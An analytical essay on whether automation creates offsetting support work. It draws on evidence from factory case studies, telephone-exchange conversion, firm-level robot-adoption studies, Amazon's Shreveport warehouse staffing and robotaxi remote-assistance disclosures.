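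More than doubling the crew on board did not necessarily double the number of sailors the Navy employed, because two crews had previously taken turns on each *Freedom* ship. Two crews of 40 to 50 make 80 to 100 sailors per ship, about the same as the single crew of 90 that replaced them. If those crew sizes are right, the Navy brought repair work back from contractors with little increase in its own staff. With only one crew, however, the ship can no longer stay at sea while crews change over.

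### More autonomous systems

The Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets intended to fly alongside its fighters with much less human control than a Predator. If one person can direct several of them, they will need fewer pilots per aircraft, but they will still need maintainers. The number of maintainers depends largely on how often the aircraft fly. CSIS suggests that some uncrewed aircraft could stay in storage in peacetime, looked after by reserve units, while their operators train on simulators. A stored aircraft needs less maintenance than a Reaper that flies 1,500 hours a year, but the maintenance work would increase quickly in a war.

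Uncrewed ships have a more severe form of the Littoral Combat Ship's problem, because nobody is on board to make repairs. CSIS cites a Pentagon plan for 140 to 240 uncrewed or optionally crewed vessels over 30 years. Such ships need machinery that can run for months without attention, or they must return to port often. Either way, most of the repair work moves to shore, where the Navy is already struggling. A GAO review of the 149 surface combat ships the Navy had in November 2024 found that the Navy still lacked enough qualified maintenance staff and spare parts, and kept postponing work.

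Most of the small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine fly only once, so the support labour goes into building, arming and delivering replacements rather than repairs, much as it does with artillery shells. Labour per target hit is therefore a better measure than labour per flying hour. Suppose a team of four works 12 hours a day and launches ten drones, three of which hit their targets. Each hit takes 16 hours of the team's labour, before counting the workshop and the supply line. Software that guides the drone through its last few seconds might raise the number of hits to six, which would halve both the team's labour per hit and the number of drones to build and deliver for each hit. A count of people per drone team would not show this saving, because the team would still have four members.

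## Factory case studies and occupational counts

Factories were replacing frontline workers with machines long before the Air Force flew drones, so industrial records cover a longer period and many more kinds of machine. Automation appears to create a lot of support work in comparisons between different factories, but much less in studies that follow the same workplace over time and in counts of occupations.

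### Comparing factories at one date

The British industrial sociologist Joan Woodward surveyed about 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex in the 1950s and described the results in *Industrial Organization* (1965). She divided them into firms that made single items or small batches to order, firms that mass-produced goods, and firms that ran continuous processes such as oil refining. The table gives her typical figures for each group.

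| | Small batches | Mass production | Continuous process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct production workers per indirect worker | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Employees per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| Workers per first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 15 |

Indirect workers, who include maintenance and clerical staff, made up a tenth of the labour force in the small-batch firms and half in the process plants. These are shares, so a firm could move from a tenth to half just by cutting direct workers.

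A refinery also differs from a tailor's workshop in many ways besides automation. It runs day and night, handles flammable liquids under pressure and loses a lot of money when it stops, so it would need many maintenance workers however many people operated it. A tailor who bought automatic cutting machines would not face any of these conditions. Woodward's figures also don't move steadily in one direction, because first-line supervisors had the most workers under them in mass production.

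Comparisons between similar industries can also mislead. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, studied robots and other computer-controlled machinery in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984). It reports that repair, installation and building trades made up 5.8% of the 1980 workforce in the car industry, where robots were already welding, and 6.1% in the aircraft industry, which did more of its welding by hand. These similar shares are poor evidence that robots made no difference, because the count includes aircraft mechanics, who work on aircraft and not on factory machinery. If all 19,603 aircraft mechanics in manufacturing worked in the aircraft industry, leaving them out would reduce its share to about 3%.

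### Following the same workplace

Jerome (1934), in *The Effects of Mechanization*, collected 356 labour-saving changes from American factories, most made in the 1920s. Together they removed about 5,600 people from the crews that did the work. Output had often risen, so producing it by the old methods would have taken about 8,600 more people than the new methods did. Nearly two-thirds of the changes removed fewer than ten people each.

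These figures leave out any extra repair or supervisory labour, so they may overstate the saving. But only an implausibly large amount of extra labour would have cancelled it. By June 1928 American industry was using about 12,000 electric trucks to move materials, and Jerome estimates that each replaced about three workers. Maintenance could have offset this only if each truck had needed about three full-time mechanics. Factory managers also reported 148 side effects of the changes, of which 16 were savings in repair and upkeep.

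James Bright of Harvard Business School examined 13 highly automated American production systems for *Automation and Management* (1958). He found that the skill a job required often rose in the early stages of mechanisation, then fell as machines took over control as well as physical work. Many people at the time had expected automation to turn machine operators into technicians. In a later paper, which OTA summarises, Bright separated three dimensions of automation. Span is how many successive operations the machinery covers, level is how far it controls itself, and penetration is how far it takes over secondary tasks such as setting up and repair. A factory with high span and low penetration still needs people for most of its support work, but greater penetration removes some of those jobs.

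In *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, Unterberger describes a pulp mill that he visited twice as a labour arbitrator. On his first visit, each operator ran two bleaching machines from the mill floor, testing the pulp, adjusting the water and adding chemicals. The fumes sometimes drove the operator into another room. On the second visit, one operator watched all six machines from an air-conditioned control room. If something went wrong, the operator slowed or stopped the process and called a supervisor or the repair staff.

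The mill had apparently gone from three operators at a time to one. Unterberger does not give the number of repairers, but the mill would have had to add two repairers on every shift to cancel the saving. He also reports wide agreement among researchers that new equipment requires more skill while engineers are still correcting its faults than afterwards.

### Looms and the weavers who tended them

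At the pulp mill, operators moved from production work to supervising machines, but their occupation stayed the same. Weaving changed similarly on a far larger scale. Bessen estimates that during the 19th century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still grew because of the scale effect.

A hand weaver threw the shuttle across the loom and beat each thread into place. A power loom did both, which left the weaver to refill shuttles, repair broken threads and restart the loom, usually while tending several others. Automatic looms then took over the refilling. Jerome compared eight cotton mills that had automatic looms with five that made similar cloth without them. The automatic looms needed about two-thirds as many weavers per loom, so fan-out, the number of looms each weaver tended, was about 50% higher.

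An occupational count would record this only as a loss of weavers. It would not show that the remaining weavers now did mostly support work, because the census still classified them as weavers. Counts of job titles can therefore understate how far work has shifted towards supervision. They can also make the shift look like job creation if an employer gives the same worker a new title.

Looms created some separate support jobs, notably that of the loom fixer, who adjusted and repaired the machines. In 1980 American manufacturers employed 17,877 loom fixers and 378,540 textile operatives, according to OTA's report. That is one fixer for about every 21 operatives, although many of those operatives were not weavers.

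### Telephone exchanges

The American telephone industry provides better evidence than most factories, because AT&T automated the same task in hundreds of cities at different times. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1919 AT&T began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial local numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used newspaper reports to date each city's conversion and census records from 1910 to 1940 to count its telephone workers. They compared changes in cities that converted with changes in cities that had not yet converted. Comparing cities within one industry avoids the problem of comparing refineries with tailors.

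Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates imply that conversion reduced the number of female operators by about 36% and total telephone employment by about 23%, although they describe the falls as nearly 50% and 30% in the text. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators, but people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The number of mechanics and electrical engineers rose, while the number of electricians fell.

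The percentage increases in technical jobs add few jobs because the industry had so few to begin with. Of every 1,000 urban telephone workers in 1920, 654 were operators and eight were electrical engineers. Mechanics were not among the ten largest occupations and numbered at most eight. A 36% cut would remove 235 operators. Tripling the numbers of both engineers and mechanics, which is more than the estimates suggest, would add at most 32 jobs.

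The number of managers rose by about 9% after conversion and the number of service inspectors by about 5%, even though the workforce shrank. The average number of workers per manager fell by about 13, compared with a sample average of 22. Feigenbaum and Gross explain that one supervisor had been able to oversee a whole row of operators. Each exchange also had its own management and may have needed a manager however few operators remained.

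Technical employment looks more favourable in national figures. The table combines the number of operators in the industry, from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), with each occupation's share of urban telephone workers, from their earlier paper.

| Year | Operators | Operators' share | Linemen and servicemen | Electricians | Electrical engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
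| 1910 | 73,000 | 54.1% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 65.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 55.3% | 13.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 55.4% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The three technical groups together grew from 14% of the workforce in 1920 to 22% in 1940, as the share of AT&T's telephones on dial service rose from almost nothing to 60%. This growth is weak evidence that automatic switches needed many more technicians, because linemen and servicemen account for all of it, and the comparison between cities showed no rise in the number of linemen after conversion. They worked mainly on the lines outside the exchange, which a growing network needed whether people or machines connected the calls. The technical share had also been 19% in 1910, before AT&T began to automate.

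The number of operators kept rising until 1930, when about a third of AT&T's telephones were already on dial, because growth in demand for calls more than offset the jobs that the switches removed. Growth in demand also explains the increase in male employment, which is a rough guide to technical work because nearly all operators were women and nearly all linemen were men. Between 1922 and 1937, the industry's male workforce grew by 24% while the number of calls grew by 36%. The number of men employed per million calls therefore fell by 9%, compared with 28% for women. If male employment is a fair guide, total support employment rose while support employment per call fell slightly.

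### Maintenance jobs since 1980

OTA thought in 1984 that computer-controlled machinery would raise the share of mechanics, repairers and installers in manufacturing employment, but that growth in their number was uncertain. Breakdowns would become more expensive as factories linked their machines together, which would give firms a reason to keep more repairers on hand. But better diagnostic equipment would shorten each repair, and some firms could insure against breakdowns instead of hiring more staff.

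OTA also found that a factory had to install a certain amount of new equipment before it needed any new maintenance staff. One shoe-machinery manufacturer that bought a single welding robot trained its electrician to repair it, while a car manufacturer with an automated welding system hired several new repairers. Small installations can therefore add maintenance work without adding jobs, at least while existing staff have time to spare.

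New jobs for mechanics could hardly have replaced lost frontline jobs one for one, because there were too few mechanics to begin with. In 1980 American manufacturing had 8.85 million operatives, who mostly ran machines or assembled goods, and 695,000 mechanics, repairers and installers. If automation had removed a tenth of the operatives, the number of mechanics would have had to more than double to offset the loss. Even a maintenance occupation that grew very fast could add few jobs. Employment of computer repairers across the economy rose by 89% between 1972 and 1980, but manufacturers employed only about 18,000 of them in 1980.

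Recent figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics allow a rough comparison with 1980. Today's category of machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights approximately matches the maintenance mechanics, millwrights and oilers in OTA's figures. The Bureau's maintenance count is for 2024, and its manufacturing total is for April 2026.

| In US manufacturing | 1980 | 2024–26 |
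|---|---|---|
| All employees | 20.4 million | 12.6 million |
| Machinery maintenance workers | 301,000 | about 269,000 |
| Machinery maintenance workers per 1,000 employees | 15 | 21 |

The support share rose by more than a third, but the number of maintenance workers fell slightly. The classifications do not match exactly, and the 1980 figure leaves out 182,000 general repairers as well as specialists such as loom fixers. Contracting out may also have moved some maintenance jobs into other industries. Still, manufacturing lost nearly 8 million jobs overall, and maintenance is unlikely to have gained that many even after allowing for these problems. Factories also produce considerably more than they did in 1980, so maintenance labour per unit of output has probably fallen.

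Automation did not cause all of those losses. OTA already cited imports, overseas production and the replacement of metal with plastic, all of which reduced factory employment without adding machines to maintain. Maintenance jobs may therefore have replaced a larger share of the jobs lost to automation than the totals suggest.

The bureau projects that employment of industrial machinery mechanics will grow 16% by 2034, adding about 71,000 jobs across all industries. That is fast growth for an occupation, but the added jobs would equal less than 1% of those manufacturing has lost since 1980.

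Other support jobs proved easier to automate than repair work. Early computer-controlled machine tools created work for specialist programmers. By 1984, machine operators could write the programs themselves on newer controls, and engineers were developing design software to generate them automatically. IBM used a robot to test the placement of pins for wiring, which largely eliminated the tests people had carried out on finished assemblies.

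Firms also have some choice over how many types of support job they create. OTA cites a German study of automated machining systems in which one firm divided the work around its system into three types of job and another into five. The second firm did not necessarily have more work to do.

### Who got the new jobs

New maintenance jobs did little for the telephone operators whom the switches displaced. Women made up about 95% of operators but only about 1% of linemen and electrical engineers. Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators from one census to the next, using family-history records to follow women who changed their names at marriage. They compared operators in cities that adopted the switches with operators elsewhere and with similar women in other jobs.

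Ten years later, operators from the converted cities were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. Many operators would have stopped working within a decade anyway, often after marrying, so the average effect was smaller than the effect on women who had wanted to stay.

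Younger women fared better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% after conversion, but the employment rate of young women who entered the labour market later did not fall. More of them became secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, usually for less. Feigenbaum and Gross find little sign that mechanical switching itself created these jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers. This happened less in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

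Some switchboard work also moved to other employers. Between 1920 and 1940, the number of operators on private switchboards in hotels, offices and other organisations outside the telephone industry rose from about 5,700 to 41,200. Callers took over much of the remaining work by dialling for themselves, and no employment count includes that work.

OTA expected few factory production workers to move directly into companies that made automated equipment, because those companies would employ mostly salaried staff and import some of their hardware. Repair work was available inside the factory, but it required a broader mix of mechanical, electrical and electronic skills than running a machine. It could also be more dangerous. According to an engineering report that Jerome cites, firms could put guards around a machine to protect its operator, but could hardly standardise repair work.

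Workers who stayed to watch the machines did not always earn more either. Many firms set wages by awarding points for different features of a job, and Bright describes an electrical company that gave half the weight to skill. With that weighting, automation could lower a worker's grade even if mistakes had become much more expensive. At the pulp mill, the company lowered the operator's job by one grade, while the union wanted a higher grade because the operator was now responsible for six machines. The company offered to restore the old grade, the union refused, and the case lapsed without a decision. Unterberger thought the result might have been quite different under the system most steelmakers used, which gave more than half the weight to responsibility.

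## Studies of firms that adopted robots

Changes in occupational counts reflect imports, recessions and changes in what people buy, as well as automation. Economists can separate these effects better by following individual firms before and after they buy industrial robots, typically by matching customs records of robot imports to payroll records. They usually compare these firms with similar firms that did not buy robots. If employment grows by 6% at the adopters and by 2% at the other firms over the same years, the estimated effect of robots is 4 percentage points. The comparison removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a recession.

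Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied about 47,000 Dutch industrial firms between 2009 and 2020, of which 218 adopted robots. Relative to comparable firms, adopters' output rose by 14.9% and their hours worked by 4.3%, so each unit of output took about 9% less labour. Labour's share of value added fell by 4.6 percentage points.

Support hours at these firms would have had to grow by 14.9% to keep pace with output. If support had been 10% of all hours before adoption, its share would have had to reach 11% to keep support hours per unit of output constant. An increase to only 10.5% would mean that support hours per unit of output had fallen by about 5%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not report support hours separately, so we cannot tell from their results whether support hours kept pace with output.

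### Growing firms and shrinking rivals

Firms often buy robots because their orders are increasing, and many of them would have hired more people anyway. Comparing them with firms whose orders are flat therefore overstates the robots' effect on employment. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that employment at German plants rose by about 5% when the plants adopted robots, but acknowledged that this estimate may be too high for this reason.

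Economists try to solve the problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes firms towards robots but has no other effect on how many people they employ. Bonfiglioli and colleagues at first found mostly insignificant changes in employment after French firms adopted robots. When they considered only the adoption that resulted from a firm's exposure to automation, they estimated that robots cut employment by 43% and raised value added per worker by 230%. French firms had tended to import robots after a period of growth, which could have hidden job losses in the simpler comparison.

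However, the French estimates are implausibly large. Together they imply that a firm nearly doubled its value added with little more than half its workers. Deng and colleagues point out that the instrument was relatively weak, meaning exposure did not predict very well which firms would buy robots. Weak instruments can produce very inaccurate estimates, so the French result is better evidence about the direction of the bias than about the number of jobs lost.

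A similar correction made no difference in Canada. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) made this correction using the falling price of robots and the share of each industry's 1995 jobs that needed manual dexterity but little verbal ability. Employment still rose with robot investment, by the same amount as in a comparison of closely matched firms. It is unclear why the two countries differ, but growing demand does not seem to explain every positive estimate.

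Adopters can also grow by taking sales from their rivals. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with non-adopters in the same industry and labour market. Employment at the adopters rose by about 15% relative to the non-adopters, which lost jobs because of the adopters' success, so the comparison counts some of the effect twice. If adopters had grown by 8% while their rivals shrank by 7%, the estimate would also be 15 points, although the industry might have gained almost no jobs.

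Even small losses at rivals can outweigh the gains at adopters, because so few firms adopt. The Dutch adopters employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample, so a 4.3% increase in their hours would add only about 0.3% to the total, and a fall of just over 0.3% at all the other firms would cancel it. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that hours at a non-adopting firm fall by 6% when adopters' share of its industry's sales rises by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation in their data on workers). Adopters' average share is about 3%. If the losses are proportional, hours at the average non-adopter fall by a little under 2%, several times the amount needed to cancel the adopters' gains.

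The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) estimates that each robot removes more than three jobs across manufacturing as a whole, even though firms that automate quickly tend to hire. Competitors that lose orders to them need fewer mechanics and supervisors, so some of the support jobs that appear at adopters may have moved from other firms.

### Fewer managers in Canada

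The Canadian research is the strongest evidence against the idea that automation generally increases supervision. Dixon combined records of robot imports from 1996 to 2017 with payroll data for about 169,000 firms. Dixon took the number of managers from a government survey of 3,981 workplaces covering 2001 to 2006.

Among matched workplaces, doubling the stock of robots was associated with about 5% fewer managers and 1% more non-managerial employees. Workplaces with more robots hired fewer managers, and more of their existing managers left. The raw change is larger. By 2006, workplaces that adopted robots had 53% as many managers as in 2001, compared with 95% at other workplaces. Because these figures are by calendar year, they do not show how closely the timing of the fall matched adoption, but Dixon reports that the fall began in the first year of adoption and that the two groups had followed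 similar trends before then.

The remaining managers each supervised more people. Dixon followed managers who stayed at the same level for two years and found that doubling the stock of robots added about 0.24 subordinates per manager, counting indirect reports. For a manager with ten subordinates, that is a little over 2% more. The counts of managers and other employees imply a larger increase, of about 6%, so the survey of individual managers is better evidence that there was an increase than of how large it was.

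Dixon's explanation is that robots make production less variable. A welding robot repeats the same movement without tiring and has no incentive to slack off or manipulate a production quota. Managers who spent much of their time checking people's effort and work quality then have less to check. Digital systems can also record output automatically, so one manager can keep track of more people.

Several other results fit this explanation. Among workplaces that reorganised, those with more robots were more likely to report that the change had improved their ability to measure performance. They also moved decisions away from managers. Non-managerial employees gained more say over training, while owners and head offices took over the choice of production technology. If firms had only been cutting surplus managers, the remaining managers would probably have gained authority.

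A change in the mix of workers' skills may also have reduced the need for managers. Doubling the robot stock was associated with about 2% fewer middle-skilled workers, but 1.5% more low-skilled production workers and 1.3% more workers with university degrees. Low-skilled work is often standardised, which makes it easier to check, and highly skilled employees can solve many problems without instructions. Dixon does not separate the effect of this change from that of the reduction in variability.

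One result fits this explanation less well. Employees at workplaces with more robots had less notice of their working hours, which Dixon interprets as a sign that robots had taken the routine work and left people with less predictable tasks. Such tasks might need more supervision. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody recorded how managers spent their time before and after the robots arrived.

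Firms might also have bought robots as part of a plan to cut management costs, in which case the robots did not cause the fall. Firms with more robots gave greater priority to quality, but Dixon finds no sign that they gave greater priority to cutting labour costs, which makes such a plan less likely. An earlier version of *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, by Dixon, Hong and Wu, found that adopters also invested more in training and were more likely to recruit managers from outside. Adopters may have wanted fewer managers but with different skills.

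The survey covers only the supervision of people, so the supervision of machines could have increased without appearing in the Canadian results. The robots also date from the early 2000s and mostly repeated fixed movements. Machines whose behaviour varies more might not reduce the need for checking in the same way.

### Why German plants gained managers

Deng and colleagues found the opposite in Germany. They studied 116 manufacturing plants that adopted robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018, using survey data on robot use instead of inferring it from imports. After adoption, the plants employed more managers, engineers and technicians.

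The difference may partly reflect timing. The German data end one year after adoption, when a plant may still be reorganising its production. The increase was largest among older managers, whose number was already rising before the robots arrived. Deng and colleagues suggest that plants need experienced managers to organise the change. If so, some of these managers are start-up labour, like the operators who followed delivery robots during the trial in Seoul, and their number might later fall. The Canadian survey covered six years, although some of its adopters had also bought their robots only recently.

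Rising demand could also have affected the German result. Deng and colleagues argue that it should not bias their findings on the mix of occupations, because in their model a growing plant expands all types of work in proportion. But a real plant that receives more orders might add a layer of management, or appoint managers before it hires the workers they will manage.

According to Deng and colleagues' summary, Barth and colleagues found that robots increased the wage premium for managers within Norwegian firms. This does not conflict with the Canadian result, because an hour of management can become more valuable even if firms need fewer hours of it, as in the O-ring model.

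### Technical and maintenance work

Technical employment grows more consistently than managerial employment. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2019) found that when Danish firms adopted robots, they laid off production workers and hired "tech workers", a group that includes engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. The firms' output rose by about 20% and their total wage bill by 8%, while the wage bill for production workers fell by 20%.

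Technical workers' share of the wage bill clearly rose in Denmark, but support intensity rose only if the technical workforce grew by more than 20%. Some of the new staff may also have designed products or improved production instead of supporting the robots, since technical workers include researchers, who do no maintenance, as well as repair technicians.

The German categories also make maintenance and supervision work hard to identify. Employment rose most clearly among engineers and technicians, but mechanics and electricians probably belong mainly to the group of qualified manual workers. Employment in that group rose by about 6%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Deng and colleagues also class "monitoring and control of machines" as a routine manual task, alongside producing and transporting goods. A worker who switches from making parts to watching the robot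 that makes them is therefore still counted as doing routine work, just as the census still counted weavers who tended automatic looms as weavers.

In the United States, Adrianto and colleagues found direct evidence of more maintenance work. Firms that adopted robots asked for more skills in maintenance, design and other technical fields from the people who would work with the robots. They did not necessarily create more maintenance jobs. A plant could hire the same number of operators and expect them to fix minor faults, which would increase maintenance hours without changing the number of mechanics.

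Adopters in the same study posted about 150% more job advertisements than comparable plants, ten times the percentage increase in employment. Advertisements are a poor measure of new jobs because plants also advertise to replace workers who leave, and may advertise one post several times. In Germany, hiring rose by 24% in the year of adoption, while employment rose by only 5%. Separations also rose, especially among simple manual workers. A plant that changes its workers' tasks may need to recruit many people without growing much.

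The Canadian figures give little support to the idea that maintenance jobs grew. Dixon's middle-skilled group shrank, and it consists of workers in occupations that require a trade qualification, a vocational certificate or a short college degree, which industrial mechanics and electricians usually have. The number of mechanics and electricians may still have increased, but not by enough to offset the losses among other middle-skilled workers, such as machinists. The growth among university graduates could include people who program robots, as well as designers and marketing staff who don't work with them.

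### What happened to frontline workers

Frontline workers generally do worse than technical workers after a firm adopts robots, but they do not always lose their jobs. In Germany, the number of simple manual workers stayed about the same, although more of them left and the plants hired replacements. In Canada, the number of low-skilled production workers rose. Some work was still too awkward for robots to do, and higher output created more of it.

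Acemoglu and colleagues studied pay as well as employment. They grouped Dutch workers by whether robots could do their tasks, for instance by separating routine blue-collar workers from everyone else. In their first estimates, hourly pay after adoption appeared to fall by about 5% for routine blue-collar workers and rise by 3.5% for everyone else. When they followed the same people over time, pay fell by only about 1% for workers in automatable tasks, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and rose by 1.5% for the rest. Much of the original gap existed because firms that later adopted robots already employed higher-earning people in the tasks that robots could not do.

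Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers and found that hours fell by about 2.7% for those in automatable tasks and 1.5% for the others. Total hours at the firms still rose because of new hires, whom this comparison leaves out. Strict Dutch dismissal rules may have limited job losses among existing staff.

Workers in other tasks, including accountants and salespeople as well as mechanics, made up about nine-tenths of the adopters' workforce. Their higher pay suggests that robots increase demand in general for the tasks left to people, but it is not specific evidence about supervision and maintenance.

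Pay at rival firms is a stronger sign that this demand spreads through an industry. When adopters' share of sales rose by one standard deviation, pay for workers in non-automatable tasks rose by about 3% even at firms without robots. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that adopters compete for these workers and push up their pay elsewhere. But the estimated effect on these workers' hours was too uncertain to show whether the industry employed more of them.

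The table compares the results by country. The French entries come from a separate study by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, which both the Dutch and German papers cite.

| Country | Supervision of people | Technical and maintenance work | Frontline work | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Fewer managers, each supervising more people | More graduates, fewer middle-skilled workers | More low-skilled workers, fewer middle-skilled | – |
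| United States | – | More maintenance and technical skills required | – | Non-adopters lose jobs |
| Netherlands | – | Higher pay for all non-automatable work, with maintenance not separated | Slightly lower pay and fewer hours for existing workers | Fewer hours at rivals |
| Germany | More managers | More engineers and technicians, unclear for skilled manual workers | No change in simple manual jobs, more turnover | – |
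| Denmark | – | More tech workers | Fewer production workers | – |
| France | – | – | Production workers' share falls | Adopters grow at rivals' expense |

In most of these countries, firms that adopted robots therefore shifted towards technical work, but none of the studies measured maintenance hours per unit of output. Managers are the only group whose numbers clearly moved in opposite directions in different countries.

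### Support work that adopters buy

All of these studies measure employment at the firms that use robots, so they don't count support work that those firms buy from other companies. A factory often pays a company called an integrator to combine robots with other equipment and program them for a particular job. The factory may also have a maintenance contract with the robots' supplier.

Researchers have good reason to leave out companies that import robots to sell to customers, because treating them as robot users would confuse selling robots with working alongside them. Dixon removed wholesalers, leasing firms and service companies that program robots for resale. The resale business is substantial, though. Sellers outside the main industry associations accounted for about 13% of the value of Canada's robot imports, and most of these sellers specialised in installing and integrating robots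 made by other companies.

The Dutch data have similar gaps. Import values cover the robot but not its installation, programming and integration, which can bring the total cost to between $50,000 and $100,000. The payroll records exclude self-employed people, and Acemoglu and colleagues also dropped employers with more than 25,000 workers because they were probably employment agencies. A self-employed programmer or a mechanic employed by a large agency would therefore be missing from the data, even if they worked at the factory every day.

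A rough calculation suggests that the missing set-up work is modest. If integrating a robot costs $100,000, all spent on labour at $50 an hour, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Spread over the 12-year useful life that Dixon assumes for a robot, that is a twelfth of a full-time job per robot. Dutch adopters average about 65 robots each, so integration would support between five and six jobs elsewhere per adopter. Repairs by outside contractors would add to this, but none of the studies estimates how much.

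Studies of local labour markets can include some of this work because they also count employees of integrators and repair firms in the same area. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, employment fell in American areas with more exposure to robots, so local support jobs did not make up for the losses there. In Germany, job growth outside manufacturing offset the factory jobs lost. Some of the new jobs may have been at firms that install and repair robots, but the total includes all other work outside manufacturing.

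## Staffing of automated warehouses and robotaxis

Studies of companies that adopt robots rarely separate maintenance from other technical work, but a few companies have published staffing figures for particular services. Amazon has said how much its newest warehouses add to its maintenance staff, and Waymo has said how many remote helpers it keeps on duty. Both sets of figures have large gaps because each company chose what to publish.

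### Amazon's hiring plans

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents, which its reporter Karen Weise discussed in a radio interview, Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs*. Amazon planned to avoid adding more than half a million jobs by 2033 while selling twice as many products. Its robotics group aimed eventually to automate 75% of operations, and the company expected to save 30 cents on each item it delivered. Amazon told the newspaper that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

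The 500,000 jobs in Amazon's plan are ones it would otherwise have created, so its workforce could stay the same size or even grow. Some coverage, including Nusca's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), nevertheless described the plan as replacing workers. The nearer target is also for avoided hires, which *Amazon robots may replace 500K-plus jobs in years ahead* (Retail Customer Experience, 2025) puts at more than 160,000 in the United States within two years.

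If sales double and Amazon's American workforce stays at about 1.2 million, labour per item falls by half. Maintenance employment would still grow if maintenance labour per item fell by less than half. Weise points out that people also buy more when Amazon delivers faster, so the scale effect doesn't depend on price alone.

### Technicians at Shreveport

According to *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024), Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 and was the first to combine eight of the company's robot systems in one building. The New York Times reported that it employed about 2,000 people, a quarter fewer than it would have needed without automation. More than 160 of them were robotics technicians. Amazon says that such warehouses need 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

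The table combines these figures on the assumption that the 160 technicians are the group that grew by 30%, and that Amazon's comparison is with the same warehouse without the robots.

| Shreveport | Without automation | With automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2,667 | 2,000 | −667 |
| Technicians | 123 | 160 | +37 |
| Everyone else | 2,544 | 1,840 | −704 |
| Technicians' share of staff | 4.6% | 8.0% | |

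For each technician it added, the warehouse needed about 19 fewer people in other jobs.

Amazon's 30% figure is probably relative to warehouses with some robots, since Del Rey reports that more than 75% of the company's orders already came from these. A warehouse with no robots would have fewer technicians, and in that case automation would have added more than 37 of them. But even if all 160 technician jobs were new, the warehouse would need 827 fewer people in other jobs, or about five for each technician.

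Amazon's forecasts, which do not rely on the documents it disputes, suggest a similar saving in labour. Amazon estimated that the new warehouses would be 25% more productive, and it planned to employ 2,500 people at Shreveport once the site was fully running. If the estimate refers to output per worker, the same work would take 3,125 people without the automation, or 625 more than planned.

Amazon's Shreveport warehouse is one of the few cases where support labour per unit of output may have risen. Each item takes 30% more maintenance labour if the warehouse ships as much as the ones Amazon compared it with, but the same amount if it ships 30% more. Amazon says the new warehouses process orders up to 25% faster but does not give the volume shipped.

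Amazon expected maintenance jobs to grow long before Shreveport opened. When it had just over 100,000 robots, its director of engineering research, Jackie Underberg, told Amazon's news site that the company would need up to three times as many maintenance technicians. By 2024 it had deployed more than 750,000 robots. If the number of technicians tripled over that period, there would be about two and a half times as many robots per technician. The increase may be smaller, because the later figure could include robots that Amazon has since retired.

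### Support work outside the technicians' jobs

Some people who support the robots also do frontline work. Gregory Moss, whom Amazon interviewed at a Californian warehouse, sorts, stores and counts items that 15 robots bring to his workstation. He is also one of 25 to 30 people on his shift who wear a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or change route. If an item falls onto the robots' floor, he can walk out and retrieve it.

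The 160 technicians at Shreveport may include people like Moss, who calls himself a "robotics tech". A warehouse with 25 to 30 such people on each of four or five shifts would have 100 to 150 in total, which is close to 160. If the 160 do include them, fewer are maintenance staff and the increase in maintenance jobs is smaller than 37.

Del Rey saw both supervision and maintenance work at another Amazon warehouse, near Nashville. A worker used a joystick to move a malfunctioning robot, and the tour started late because staff were repairing one of the robot systems.

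Amazon officials say in WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* that automation shifts jobs from physical labour to quality management and robot maintenance rather than replacing them. At Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, new maintenance jobs offset only a small part of the labour that the robots saved. Workers can also spend the time that robots save on more frontline work. Amazon's first warehouse robots, which it acquired in 2012, brought shelves to workers who had previously walked 10 to 20 miles a day. Amazon then expected those workers to pick more items per hour.

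### What robotaxi companies disclose

In early 2026, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

Their reasons varied. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo treated both the frequency and its ratio of helpers to vehicles as trade secrets. Tesla named its two remote centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many people worked in either.

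The refusals make it impossible to compare escalation rates, but the rates alone would not show how much labour each company needs. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a helper answers, so a car could send many requests and still take up little of the helpers' time.

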